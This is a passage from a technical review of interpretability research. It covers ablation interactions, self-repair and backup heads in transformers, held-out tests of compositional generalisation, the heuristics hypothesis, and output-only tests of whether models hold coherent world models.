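Aghilar and colleagues therefore report three numbers for each component. The unique part is what the component adds in the least favourable context. The redundant part is how much more it adds on its own than in that context, and the synergistic part is how much more it adds in the best context than on its own. In the example, these are 0, 0 and 0.5. They could test all 1,024 subsets of ten heads in GPT-2 Small, and the method separated redundant backup heads from pairs that work together.

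In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) avoid most of the computation by removing one chosen group of components, S, and measuring how much this increases the effect of ablating another component, u. They prove that the change in u's effect on the logits is exactly the sum of the interactions of every size that link u to members of S. This takes two ablation runs for each candidate u, plus two runs that all candidates share. The method finds the components that compensate for the loss of S, but researchers have to choose S first.

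### How the scale changes the result

Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and the right one leads by a margin of 3 logits. Components A and B each contribute 2 logits to the margin, and the rest of the network contributes −1. The three measures below come from the same four runs.

| Measure | Intact | Without A | Without B | Without both | I(A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
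| Probability of the right answer | 0.953 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.24 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The two components' contributions to the margin add up. Measured by probability, the components seem partly redundant, and measured by accuracy they look fully redundant, because ablating either one alone leaves accuracy unchanged.

The interaction can also be negative. If the intact margin is 1 and each component contributes 4, the interaction is still 0 in the margin, but −0.64 in probability and −1 in accuracy. So two components with purely additive contributions can look like backups for each other on prompts the model answers correctly with a large margin, and look as if each works only with the other on prompts it answers correctly with a small one.

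Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this point in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. The size of the interaction between a component and the signals that bypass it depends on how far the change of input moves each, and on how sharply the output measure curves between the four runs. The interaction is zero if the measure is a linear function of the activations.

They also compared two ways of scoring each attention head. One copies the head's activation from an altered prompt into the normal run, and the other copies its normal activation into the altered run. If contributions added up, both scores would be equal. In GPT-2 Small, the two rankings of the heads almost agreed (a correlation of 0.996) when the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. On the task with Mary and John, the correlation was 0.51 when the altered prompt had entirely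 different names. The same comparison in GPT-2 Medium gave a correlation of 0.15.

The margin in logits is therefore the best measure to start with, although it isn't exactly additive, because the network rescales the residual stream before it computes the logits. Dividing the interaction by the sum of the separate effects can also mislead, because the ratio can be large even when the interaction is small. The largest such ratio in *Empirical Margin Sensitivity*, 0.678, comes from dividing 0.122 by 0.180, and the paper bases its conclusions on the undivided figures.

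### Self-repair

A network can compensate for an ablation within the same run, which is called *self-repair*. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla language model and 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact. They distinguished two effects of a layer on the logit of the model's top answer. The *direct effect* is what the layer's output adds to that logit while everything else stays the same. The *total effect* is how much the logit changes when the layer is ablated and later layers can respond.

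The total effect of ablating a layer should usually be at least as large as the layer's direct effect, since the ablation can also disrupt later layers. It was often much smaller. In the reported examples, after one attention layer was ablated, a later attention layer contributed more. Some late blocks of neurons that normally lower the top answer's logit also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together made up for about 70% of the drop in the logit. The model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation for this compensation.

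Self-repair hides a component's importance. Suppose A adds 2 to the margin and B, which normally adds nothing, adds 1.4 when A is missing. Then D(A) = 0.6, D(B) = 0 and D(A and B) = 2, so I = 1.4. Ranking components by single ablations would underrate A and miss B.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the measurements to single attention heads, several families of models and ordinary text. They define

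self-repair = (change in the logit) − (change in the head's direct effect)

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but it was incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the logit rose after the ablation.

Rushing and Nanda found two causes that involve no backup component. First, removing a head usually shrinks the residual stream, so the final rescaling step enlarges what is left. Their rough estimate is that this offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect. The second cause is *anti-erasure*. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the net contribution is 0.3. Ablating the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

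### Backups or counterweights

Newer studies confirm that compensation occurs but disagree about how it works. Gong and colleagues returned to the task where GPT-2 Small must complete a sentence with "Mary". Ablating three "name mover" heads that help write the name changed the margin by only 0.28 from its original 2.57. Ablating them together with eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. When the researchers ablated the name movers but prevented the heads their method had picked out from changing their outputs, the margin fell sharply, so changes in those heads do compensate for the loss.

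Compensation also depends on what is removed. Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads, which did similar damage but did not expose the same backups. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) similarly reports that compensation in an image model depended on the content of the missing block. Disturbances of the same size without that content did not reproduce the compensation.

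Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, reject the idea that components wait in reserve. They asked four language models whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect on the answer. The researchers weakened the signal from these neurons in steps and measured the contribution E of each later component:

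E = own + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the signal, where 1 is its normal value and −1 is the value for the opposite answer. Of the 81 directions tested, 68 followed a straight line reasonably well, whereas a component that switches on only after the signal disappears should produce a bend. For 52 of these directions γ was negative, which makes them *counterweights* that push against the signal, but less as it weakens. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation in the cases checked.

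This is good evidence for anti-erasure as a general mechanism, but it covers only one task, one token position, and components connected with words for truth and falsehood. Other results suggest that both mechanisms exist. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten information-retrieving heads from Pythia-410M, one at a time. Suppression by other heads fell almost to zero, while the net contribution of backup heads rose. Cutting only the direct input from the retrieval heads to selected backup heads did not produce the same rise, so these backups don't simply react to the missing direct input.

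The label "backup" may also be too broad. Four of the eight backup heads in GPT-2 Small behave much like name movers, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of these had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were present. Another backup head did fit the label, with its effect rising from 0.05 to 0.31 after the name movers were removed.

The largest interaction shows that a negative interaction doesn't have to mean that both groups of heads are necessary. Ablating the 26 heads known to take part in the task lowered the margin by 4.75, and ablating the other 118 lowered it by 1.44. Ablating all 144 lowered it by only 3.68, so the interaction was about −2.5. The 118 heads raise the margin when the 26 are intact but push the model towards the wrong name when the 26 are ablated.

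### What replaces a missing component

Every D in the formula depends on the value that researchers substitute for the component's output. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of damage that this substitution can do. *Deletion* removes information that later steps need. *Spoofing* inserts misleading information, such as a value that belongs to a different input or one that conflicts with the rest of the activations. An importance score should measure only the damage from deletion.

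They compared four ways to replace a component's output with something that doesn't depend on the input. *Zero ablation* uses zeros, *mean ablation* uses the component's average output, and *resampling* uses its output on another, randomly chosen input. *Optimal ablation* uses the constant that harms the model's performance least, which they find by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

On the task with the names, they also tried a replacement from a matched prompt with different names. This keeps spoofing low, but such prompts are hard to build for most tasks. The last column shows how closely each method's ranking of the components agreed with the ranking from this replacement.

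| Method | Damage under optimal ablation as a share of damage under this method (median) | Rank correlation with matched prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resampling | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

Optimal ablation removes as much information about the input as the other three methods, so the extra damage those methods do must come from spoofing. For the typical component, spoofing accounted for most of zero ablation's measured effect. Optimal ablation can still cause some spoofing, because every constant may give later layers slightly misleading input.

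Spoofing can create spurious interactions. Suppose components A and B both output 5 on every input, and a later step works as long as their sum is above 4. Zeroing either one leaves a sum of 5, so the step still works, but zeroing both leaves 0 and breaks it. A and B then look like backups for each other, although neither carries any information about the input. Mean ablation replaces each output with its mean, which is also 5, so ablating A, B or both causes no loss.

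Ahmad and colleagues point out that the usual methods also remove different amounts of a signal from different prompts. On their scale, replacing an activation with the value v gives it the strength

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

where m is the midpoint between the activations for a true statement and its false partner, and Δ is the partner's activation minus the current one. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 for the true statement and 1 for the false one. Zeroing it gives λ = 2(2 − 0) / (1 − 3) = −2 for the true statement, which goes beyond the −1 that a swap with the false one would give. For the false statement it gives λ = +2, so the "ablation" doubles the normal signal. Replacing the activation with 2 removes the signal in both cases.

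When researchers measure interactions with optimal ablation, they must also decide whether to reuse the constants found for A and B separately or search for a new pair, since the best separate constants may not be the best pair. A new search can lower D(A and B), and therefore I, but not raise them, so researchers should say which constants they used.

### Synergy and redundancy among components

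Among single neurons, the evidence for systematic interactions is fairly weak. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) measured I for 184 pairs of important neurons in Llama-3.2-3B and 43 pairs in Qwen3-4B. The largest interactions were between late layers. Each prompt's total interaction correlated at only about 0.2 with the error that the separate effects left unexplained, so the paper still ranks neurons by adding up their separate effects. With 16 prompts, this test could easily miss a moderate relation, and it doesn't show that each interaction is small.

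The contributions of heads that work together are less additive. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) tested this on *induction*, in which a model continues a sequence by copying what followed an earlier occurrence of the same token. It separately ablated a community of linked heads, five heads within it, and the rest of the community. The damage from ablating the two parts did not sum to the damage from ablating the whole community, a mismatch the paper attributes to redundancy. It repeated the ablations in six models.

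Other studies measure synergy and redundancy from activity alone. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) recorded attention heads in Gemma 3 4B and other models during six kinds of task, then calculated how much information each pair of heads carries jointly over time. Information is redundant if either head provides it and synergistic if only the two together do. A review of such work, *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), reports that ablating synergistic heads disproportionately harms performance on complex tasks, compared with ablating redundant ones.

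These scores aren't a substitute for I. If two neurons both respond to even numbers and each add 1 to the same logit, their activity is completely redundant, but their contributions are additive. Some of the scores also have a fixed sign. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) approximates its score for a pair of heads by their mutual information, which can't be negative, so the positive scores it reports for every pair in the first layers of GPT-2 and BERT aren't a discovery about those networks.

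### Adding up inside a shared variable

A network can add the contributions of many narrow rules into one shared variable and compute every answer from that variable. Additive contributions to this variable therefore don't rule out a unified world model.

Transformers compiled from written programs show that a network with explicit variables can be almost perfectly additive. The tool Tracr compiles a program into the weights of a transformer and gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured interactions between components and the signals that bypass them in 129 such transformers. In 99 of them, every interaction was below 0.00001. Interactions can arise when an operation combines two changing quantities, for example by comparing two counts. The programs are small and don't test fan-out.

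Bayes's rule even requires additivity in some cases. In the task with a hidden parent and its children, independent pieces of evidence add up in the parent's log-odds. Suppose components A and B each supply one piece, with p = 0.8, and the network predicts the sibling from its belief about the parent.

| Query | Log-odds intact | Loss without A or without B | Loss without both | I(A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
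| Parent | 2.773 | 1.386 | 2.773 | 0 |
| Sibling | 1.179 | 0.425 | 1.179 | 0.329 |

Both answers come from the same variable, but only the parent's log-odds are additive, because the formula for the sibling is nonlinear. A heuristic ensemble can also give non-additive results, for example if its votes pass through a step that saturates.

A more informative test is whether contributions can reach an answer without passing through the shared variable x. Researchers can ablate a group of neurons A while holding x at its value from the intact run, and repeat this for several queries. Suppose removing A lowers the correct answer's score by 2 on each of three queries when x is not held fixed.

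| Network | Loss on the three queries | Loss with x held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| A feeds only x, and all answers read x | 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| A contains separate rules for each answer | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Two answers read x, and one has its own rules | 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 2 |

All three networks have the same ordinary losses and could be perfectly additive, but holding x fixed distinguishes them. It also prevents self-repair by later components that respond only to x.

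The test works only if researchers locate x accurately. If they hold only part of x fixed, some of the loss remains and looks like a bypass. If they hold fixed a direction that combines separate copies of x, the loss can disappear even though each answer depends on its own copy. They should therefore find the direction with one query and measure the losses on the others, as in the cross-query transfer test. In a network with three copies, holding the first query's copy fixed would give losses of 0, 2 and 2.

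## Performance on new combinations of familiar parts

Researchers can also leave a network intact and change its inputs. They train it on some combinations of familiar parts and test it on the others.

Suppose an object has a colour, a shape and a size, each with ten possible values, which gives 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 combinations. A network that works like a table has to store an answer for each combination, so if training covers 900 of them, it can only guess on the other 100. A factored model learns what each of the 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 values contributes and how to combine the contributions, so it can work out answers for the missing 100. With six such factors, there are a million combinations but only 60 values.

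The number of combinations that training must include depends on how the network represents them. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) considers image models that represent an object as a sum of one vector for each of its properties. In such a model, three combinations determine a fourth:

h(red square) = h(red circle) + h(blue square) − h(blue circle)

The paper shows that two combinations per value can then be enough for perfect accuracy on all the unseen ones. With ten colours and ten shapes, this means 20 of the 100 combinations. But these 20 have to be linked. If five of the colours occur only with five of the shapes, and the other colours only with the other shapes, the equation can't connect the two groups.

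The paper also found that the pretrained models that generalised well had highly linear representations, and that being able to decode colour and shape was not enough for them to generalise. A probe may separate every red object in the training set from the rest but still misclassify a red square it has never seen.

### What to leave out of training

If researchers train a network on a random 70% of the 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99 and test it on the rest, almost every test sum has a close neighbour in the training set. For 50 + 50, the probability that 49 + 50, 51 + 50, 50 + 49 and 50 + 51 are all held out too is 0.3⁴, or 0.8%. The network could therefore do well on the test by recalling a neighbour's answer and adding or subtracting one.

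Removing a whole block of combinations from training leaves some test cases far from any training example. If training omits every sum in which both numbers are between 40 and 60, the nearest training example to 50 + 50 is 11 steps away. Each number from 40 to 60 still occurs in training, but only with partners outside that range.

Testing on numbers above 99 is different because the numbers themselves are new. A network that has learned a separate vector for each number has none for 150, even if it has a general way of adding the vectors.

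| What researchers hold out | What could succeed without a factored model | Why a factored model could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random combinations | Adjusting the answer of a close neighbour | Training doesn't link all the values |
| A whole block | Smooth interpolation across the gap | Some step occurs only inside the block |
| Values outside the training range | Extending a simple trend | It has not learned the new values |

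### A hole in the addition table

In *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) compared holding out problems at random with holding out a whole block. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on five kinds of maths problem, including sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. When they trained it on a random 70% of the problems, it answered all the others correctly. They then removed the 441 sums in which both numbers were from 40 to 60, and trained on the rest. The model got the sums near the edge of the block right but failed on those in the middle.

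The model had more training examples than in the random split, so a lack of data can't explain the hole in its accuracy. The hole also appeared when the researchers moved the held-out square, and when they extended the range to 499 and enlarged the square in proportion. GPT-2 made no mistakes when the square was half as wide. Hu and colleagues conclude that the model relies on similar examples instead of a general rule for addition.

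When the model wrote out its working digit by digit, it failed on a different set of sums. It got sums such as 42 + 43 right, even in the middle of the square, but failed on 47 + 48, which requires the step 4 + 4 + 1 in the tens column. Every sum with this step was inside the square. This failure is milder because a model could use one procedure for all sums and still look up each digit step in a table. It would then fail exactly where the table has a missing entry.

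Removing a block also changes what the network learns. Hu and colleagues repeated the test with small transformers trained on addition modulo 59. Other researchers had found that such networks add numbers as angles, like Sager and colleagues' networks. The transformers reached 100% accuracy with a random split, but holes appeared when Hu and colleagues removed a square containing about 8% of the sums from the training data. A network trained without the square may never develop the method it would have learned from a random split. Its failure is therefore not evidence that a network trained on the random split relies on similar examples.

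Larger models gave more mixed results. The researchers used sums in base 9, which are rarer than ordinary sums in language models' training text. Llama-2-7B, trained from random weights, got 30.2% of the sums inside the square right, compared with 92% under a random split. When they fine-tuned the pretrained version, there was no clear hole. But a hole reappeared when they replaced the digits 0 to 8 with the letters A to I, although the structure of the task was the same. Pretraining had apparently given the model skills tied to familiar digits.

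GPT-3.5 did much better. Hu and colleagues held out a square containing 18.5% of all sums of two numbers below 700, leaving the sums in the middle about 150 steps from the nearest training example. The fine-tuned model got 97.5% of the held-out sums right, compared with 99.98% under a random split. The researchers interpret the remaining errors as a small hole, but a model could hardly reach 97.5% by copying neighbours that far away. GPT-3.5 may have seen base-9 sums in pretraining, so the held-out sums were not necessarily new to it.

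All of these models are now several generations old, and GPT-2's failure is not evidence of how well current models do arithmetic. But the experiment does show that a network can score perfectly on a random split and still fail on a held-out block.

### New combinations in simulated videos

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained video generators from scratch on simulated scenes of moving shapes, so they knew exactly which scenes the training data contained.

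In the simplest task, the model saw three frames of a ball moving at constant speed and had to generate the rest of the video. For speeds and sizes within the training range, the lowest reported error in the ball's velocity was 0.012, close to the 0.010 error from measuring velocity in the true videos. Outside that range, the same model's error was 0.427. More training data did not reliably reduce the out-of-range error. A medium-sized model had errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 after training on 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million videos, respectively.

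The researchers tested new combinations using scenes in which objects fall and collide. Each scene contained a red ball and four of eight other types of object, which gives 70 possible sets. They kept ten sets for testing and trained the model on 6, 30 or 60 of the others. People then judged whether the generated videos were physically plausible.

| Sets in training | Implausible videos, familiar sets | Implausible videos, new sets |
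|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 2% | 10% |

The 67% may be more informative about how the model works than the improvement to 10%. The six training sets already included every pair of object types, so a model that tracked each object and had learned how any two types collide would in principle have had what it needed to predict new combinations. Six sets of four can contain at most 24 of the 56 possible groups of three, whereas 60 sets contain nearly all of them. We would therefore expect this improvement if the model had learned how particular groups of objects behave together. The number of videos also rose tenfold, which may have contributed to the improvement, although the model already did well on familiar sets with the least data.

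The video models handled some blocks better than GPT-2 did. When Kang and colleagues removed square regions of starting velocities from videos of two colliding balls, the predictions inside these regions were about as good as for familiar velocities. This is less surprising than it looks. If two balls with masses m₁ and m₂ collide head-on without losing energy, the first ball's new velocity is

v₁′ = ((m₁ − m₂)v₁ + 2m₂v₂) / (m₁ + m₂)

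For fixed masses, this is a weighted sum of the starting velocities. A network can fill a gap in such a smooth function from the examples around it, without having learned the law. The errors were large beyond the range of the training data.

Interpolation also failed when the gap between training speeds was too wide. Models trained only on balls with speeds of 1.0 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4.0 tended to speed up or slow down balls with speeds in between, making their motion resemble the training videos. With a narrower gap, most predictions were correct.

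Newer video models produce far more realistic scenes. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) reports that Google's Veo-3 can show a basketball bouncing downstairs in a way that respects gravity and momentum. But outside researchers can't easily tell which similar scenes were in its training data, so this doesn't test new combinations. The survey *World Models* (2026) still concludes that current video models capture regularities that accompany physical behaviour but do not enforce physical laws.

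### The heuristics hypothesis

Some researchers accept that networks can handle new combinations but deny that this requires a unified world model. The strongest version of their view, the *heuristics hypothesis* of 2024, is that a network consists entirely of heuristics, which are simple local functions it learns from its training data, such as lookups, yes-or-no conditions or small pieces of arithmetic. Each layer contains many heuristics, and later layers use their outputs.

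A network can handle new inputs by combining rules it has already learned. For example, some ciphers shift every letter by a fixed number of places. A network with 26 one-place rules, such as "a becomes b", could apply them three times to shift a word by three places, even if training never included that shift. According to the heuristic-ensemble hypothesis, what looks like complex reasoning is a long chain of such steps.

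The counting argument doesn't refute this view. Suppose the price of sending a parcel is the sum of separate charges for its weight, destination and delivery speed, each with ten possible values. A network could get the right price for all 1,000 combinations with thirty rules that each add one charge. It could use another thirty rules to predict the delivery time, without the two sets sharing a description of the parcel. Success on held-out combinations therefore rules out a table of whole cases, but not an ensemble of rules whose outputs are added together.

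In one experiment, Kang and colleagues trained a video model on clips in which either a blue square moved or a red ball bounced off a wall, but never both. The model correctly generated videos in which both moved. It could have done this with a model of the whole scene or with separate rules for the square and the ball.

Critics object that the hypothesis can explain any result, because every computation breaks down into simple steps, just as every computer program breaks down into logic gate operations. Even the coordinate network on the grid consists of local rules, such as "'right' raises x by one unless x is already 2". Proponents reply that the hypothesis predicts that people will be able to understand the rules. But a computer is hard to understand even though the logic gates it is made of are easy to understand.

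The hypothesis becomes testable if its proponents limit what counts as a heuristic, for example by limiting how many parts of the input a rule may depend on or how many later computations may use its output. A strict limit on later uses excludes fan-out, so the hypothesis describes a heuristic ensemble. Without that limit, the hypothesis is compatible with a unified world model, because some local rules could compute a shared variable that all the others use.

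### Held-out cases that still discriminate

A held-out case can distinguish a heuristic ensemble from a unified world model only if the local rules give a wrong answer or none, but the situation's state determines the right one. In the earlier grid example, the token never reached the top-right corner during training. The table adds a new query, whether the token's column and row numbers are equal, and shows what rules learned on the other eight squares would output for that corner.

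| Query | Correct answer | Answer from local rules |
|---|---|---|
| Which column? | 2 | 2 |
| Which moves are legal? | Left and down | Left and down |
| How far from the bottom-left corner? | 4 | 4 if separate rules for column and row add up; none if each rule covers one pair |
| Are the column and row numbers equal? | Yes | "No" from rules about one coordinate; none from rules about pairs |

The first two queries can't separate a heuristic ensemble from a unified world model, because the old rules still work on them. The distance query excludes the rule network, but not a network that has fewer distance rules and adds their outputs together.

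The last query is the most informative. In training, every token in column 2 was in row 0 or row 1, so the rule "column 2 means no" was always right. In the corner, that rule and the matching rule for row 2 are both wrong. Adding votes from the two coordinates doesn't help. The votes for column 0 and row 0 would have to sum to more than zero, as would those for column 1 and row 1. The votes for column 0 and row 1 would have to sum to less than zero, as would those for column 1 and row 0. But each pair of sums adds up the same four votes, and their total can't be both positive and negative.

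A coordinate network answers correctly if it compares x with y. But it might instead have learned to say "yes" only when both numbers are 0 or both are 1, and it would then fail on other equal pairs despite representing the coordinates. A failure is therefore weaker evidence than a success. A single yes-or-no answer could also be right by luck, so researchers could hold out five of the squares on a ten-by-ten board where the numbers are equal. Guessing would have a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right, and the misleading rules would get none right.

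The same approach works for other tasks:

1. Decide which local rules to allow, for example rules that depend on at most two parts of the input.
2. Find the allowed rules that fit the training data, and record what they predict for each held-out case.
3. Discard the cases that these rules get right, along with those that a nearest-neighbour method or smooth interpolation gets right.
4. Check that the remaining cases need no value or step that was missing from training.
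5. Test the network on those cases with several queries.

Kang and colleagues ran one experiment that comes close to this standard. They trained a model on videos of red balls and blue squares, then showed it the opening frames of videos with a blue ball or a red square. The model turned the blue balls into squares and the red squares into balls in all 1,400 tests. The rule "blue objects are squares" had always held in training but was wrong here, and the opening frames showed the correct shape. This is strong evidence that the model did not carry the object's shape forward as a separate variable. Doing so would have helped little in training, since each colour occurred with only one shape.

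The addition experiments are harder to interpret. Rules like those that Nikankin and colleagues found in language models could still work inside the missing square. For example, a network could learn from other sums that two numbers ending in 0 have a sum ending in 0. GPT-3.5's 97.5% could therefore come from many overlapping rules. (The held-out contexts in the study of a hidden parent and its children are open to the same doubt.)

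Even success on a discriminating case shows only that the network has a general method for that query. It could have separate general methods for other queries. Researchers would need the cross-query transfer test to find out whether the methods use the same variable.

### What a competent agent must encode

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must encode a predictive model of its environment. They define a world model as an estimate of the *transition probabilities* P(s′ | s, a), the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′.

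The theorem assumes the following:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities don't change, and every state can be reached from every other.
- The agent observes the state fully. Its history and its goal together determine its next action.
- A goal is a sequence of up to n steps to complete, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences.
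- For every goal of this kind, the agent's probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest probability that any agent could achieve.

Anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its actions can then estimate each transition probability P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error is at most about 0.07. For a rare transition with P = 0.01, the bound is about 0.015, which is larger than P. An agent could therefore meet the conditions without knowing that some rare transitions are possible.

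The proof uses goals that offer a choice between two bets. Suppose pressing a button opens a door with probability 0.3. If the agent starts with action a, it succeeds when the door opens at most k times in ten presses, and if it starts with action b, it succeeds when the door opens more than k times. The probability of at most two openings is 0.38 and of at most three is 0.65, so the best agent bets on "more than k" for k = 2 and on "at most k" for k = 3. An observer who sees it switch at 3 can estimate the probability as 3/10.

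The result doesn't extend to agents that optimize only for the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that it may be impossible to learn anything about the transition probabilities from such an agent, even a perfect one.

The researchers also tested agents that violate the assumptions. In a random environment with 20 states and five actions, every agent failed completely on some goals. They still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

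Later work weakens the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, if δ is below one half, and to agents that can't fully observe the state. It also shows that choices between two sequences are enough for agents that don't act at random. *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* (Goyal and Yadav) proves a related result for partly hidden environments that an experimenter can repeatedly reset. In these environments, the agent must encode a model of what it will observe.

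However, the theorem establishes very little about the model's internal form. The model is derived from the agent's behaviour, not its activations, and Richens and colleagues say the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model, for example to plan. Cifuentes makes this limit clearer. In his proof, the agent can choose its first action and then move at random, because the goals have no deadline, so all its knowledge of the environment is in that first choice.

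A table could supply these choices. An environment with 20 states and five actions has up to 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities. At 100 bets per probability, the table would need up to 200,000 entries. An observer could recover the transition probabilities from the table, but each entry would be a separate rule for a single goal, so the agent would be a heuristic ensemble by the definitions used here. An agent that stored the 2,000 probabilities and calculated its choices from them would make the same bets.

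Richens and colleagues also criticise interventions as evidence for a world model. They argue that if researchers assume an agent will adapt sensibly when they alter its internal state, they have already assumed that it has a causal model. The objection is fair when researchers take consistency for granted, but the consistency test measures it, and a network can fail the test.

A block hold-out could show whether an agent looks up its bets in a table or computes them from stored transition probabilities. Researchers would let the agent experience a transition but leave every bet about it out of training. The table would have no entries for those bets, but an agent that uses the probabilities could still place them correctly.

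## Tests that use only a model's outputs

Researchers can test a network without looking inside it by choosing inputs with known consequences and checking whether the outputs are consistent with them. This method can be used on commercial models whose activations are not public.

### Same state, same future

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, developed an output-only test for domains that are *deterministic finite automata*, systems with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. Two histories that lead to the same state allow the same continuations. If the automaton has no duplicate states, two histories that lead to different states differ in at least one legal continuation.

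A small example uses a token on a row of four squares, numbered 0 to 3 from left to right. The token starts on square 0 and moves left or right. Unlike in the grid example, a history cannot contain a move off either end.

| Square | Legal next moves | Legal sequences of two moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | right | right-left, right-right |
| 1 | left, right | left-right, right-left, right-right |
| 2 | left, right | left-left, left-right, right-left |
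| 3 | left | left-left, left-right |

Squares 1 and 2 allow the same next moves, so checking only the next move can't show whether a model confuses them. Vafa and colleagues give a more extreme case, a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows in which play continues until the board is full. A model that picks one of the seven columns at random, without using any information about the board, makes a legal next move in more than 99% of states.

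Their *compression* measure uses pairs of histories that lead to the same state. On the row, "right" and "right, right, left" both end on square 1. A pair scores 1 if the model allows the same continuations after both histories and 0 if it doesn't.

The *distinction* measures use histories that lead to different states, such as "right, right" (square 2) and "right" (square 1). Let B be the set of continuations that are legal after the first history but not after the second, leaving out any whose earlier moves already separate the two. Up to a length of four moves, B contains left-left, left-right-left-left and right-left-left-left. Let B* be the corresponding set for the model, built from the continuations that it allows. Then

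recall = share of B that the model allows after the first history and rejects after the second

precision = share of B* that is really legal after the first history and illegal after the second

If B* contains left-left and right-right, recall is 1/3 and precision is 1/2. Researchers need to measure both compression and distinction, because a model that allows every move after every history has perfect compression but a distinction recall of zero.

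Language models give almost every token some probability, so Vafa and colleagues count a move as allowed only if its probability is above 1%.

### Taxi routes in Manhattan

They applied the measures to transformers trained on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gives the starting point and the destination, followed by directions such as "north" or "southeast". The state consists of the current intersection and the destination.

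One model learned from the shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and a third from random walks. All three nearly always predicted a legal next turn, and 96% to 99% of their complete routes were valid. The researchers then forced detours by replacing some of the models' turns with random legal ones.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes, 1% of turns replaced | Valid routes, 50% replaced |
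|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 69% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 52% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% | 97% |

The low distinction scores are hard to interpret because a model with a perfect map would also give most legal turns a probability below 1% if it had learned to take only the shortest route. The low compression scores are stronger evidence against these two models, because a model with a perfect map would make the same choices at an intersection regardless of how it got there.

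The random-walk model's score of 0.50 makes it look less accurate than it is. For each pair of histories, the researchers sampled 30 continuations, and a single turn below the threshold made the pair fail. If a continuation has 40 turns and mismatches are independent, a mismatch rate of one turn in 1,700 would lower the score to about 0.5. When they compared only the next turn, the model scored 100%.

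The scores also depend on the threshold. At 0.01%, the random-walk model scored 0.79 on compression, 1.00 on distinction precision and 0.97 on distinction recall. At 0.0001%, its compression score rose to 0.99 but its recall fell to 0.11. The model's scores at 0.01% are fairly good, although Vafa and colleagues conclude that every model is incoherent at every threshold.

The researchers also drew the map implied by each model's routes. They kept the real intersections and added a real street whenever a direction matched one. Otherwise, they added a false street to the nearby intersection from which the largest number of the following directions were legal. The random-walk model's map had many impossible streets. Some were labelled northwest but ran east, and others needed flyovers.

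As a control, they corrupted correct routes so that the share containing an error matched that of the model's routes. The map reconstructed from these corrupted routes was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors are not just isolated slips in writing out a route. The model could still have an accurate map but lose track of its position on it. If its internal position is one intersection too far north, its next directions fit the streets there, and the procedure draws a false street to that place. The control doesn't imitate this kind of error well, because it relabels only a single direction in a correct route.

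Transformers do better on these tests when trained for longer. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained a standard transformer on the random walks for six passes instead of one. It scored 0.65 on compression. When random turns replaced 75% of its own, it completed 85% of routes, compared with 74% in the original study.

Teoh and colleagues also changed the training objective. A transformer can attend to the whole history, so ordinary training does little to make it keep a running summary of the state. They added a small network trained to predict the transformer's next final-layer activations from its current ones and the next token. This raised compression to 0.71 and detour success to 95%. But a model trained with another method, JTP, completed 87% of the detour routes with a compression score of only 0.32, so the two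 measures don't always improve together.

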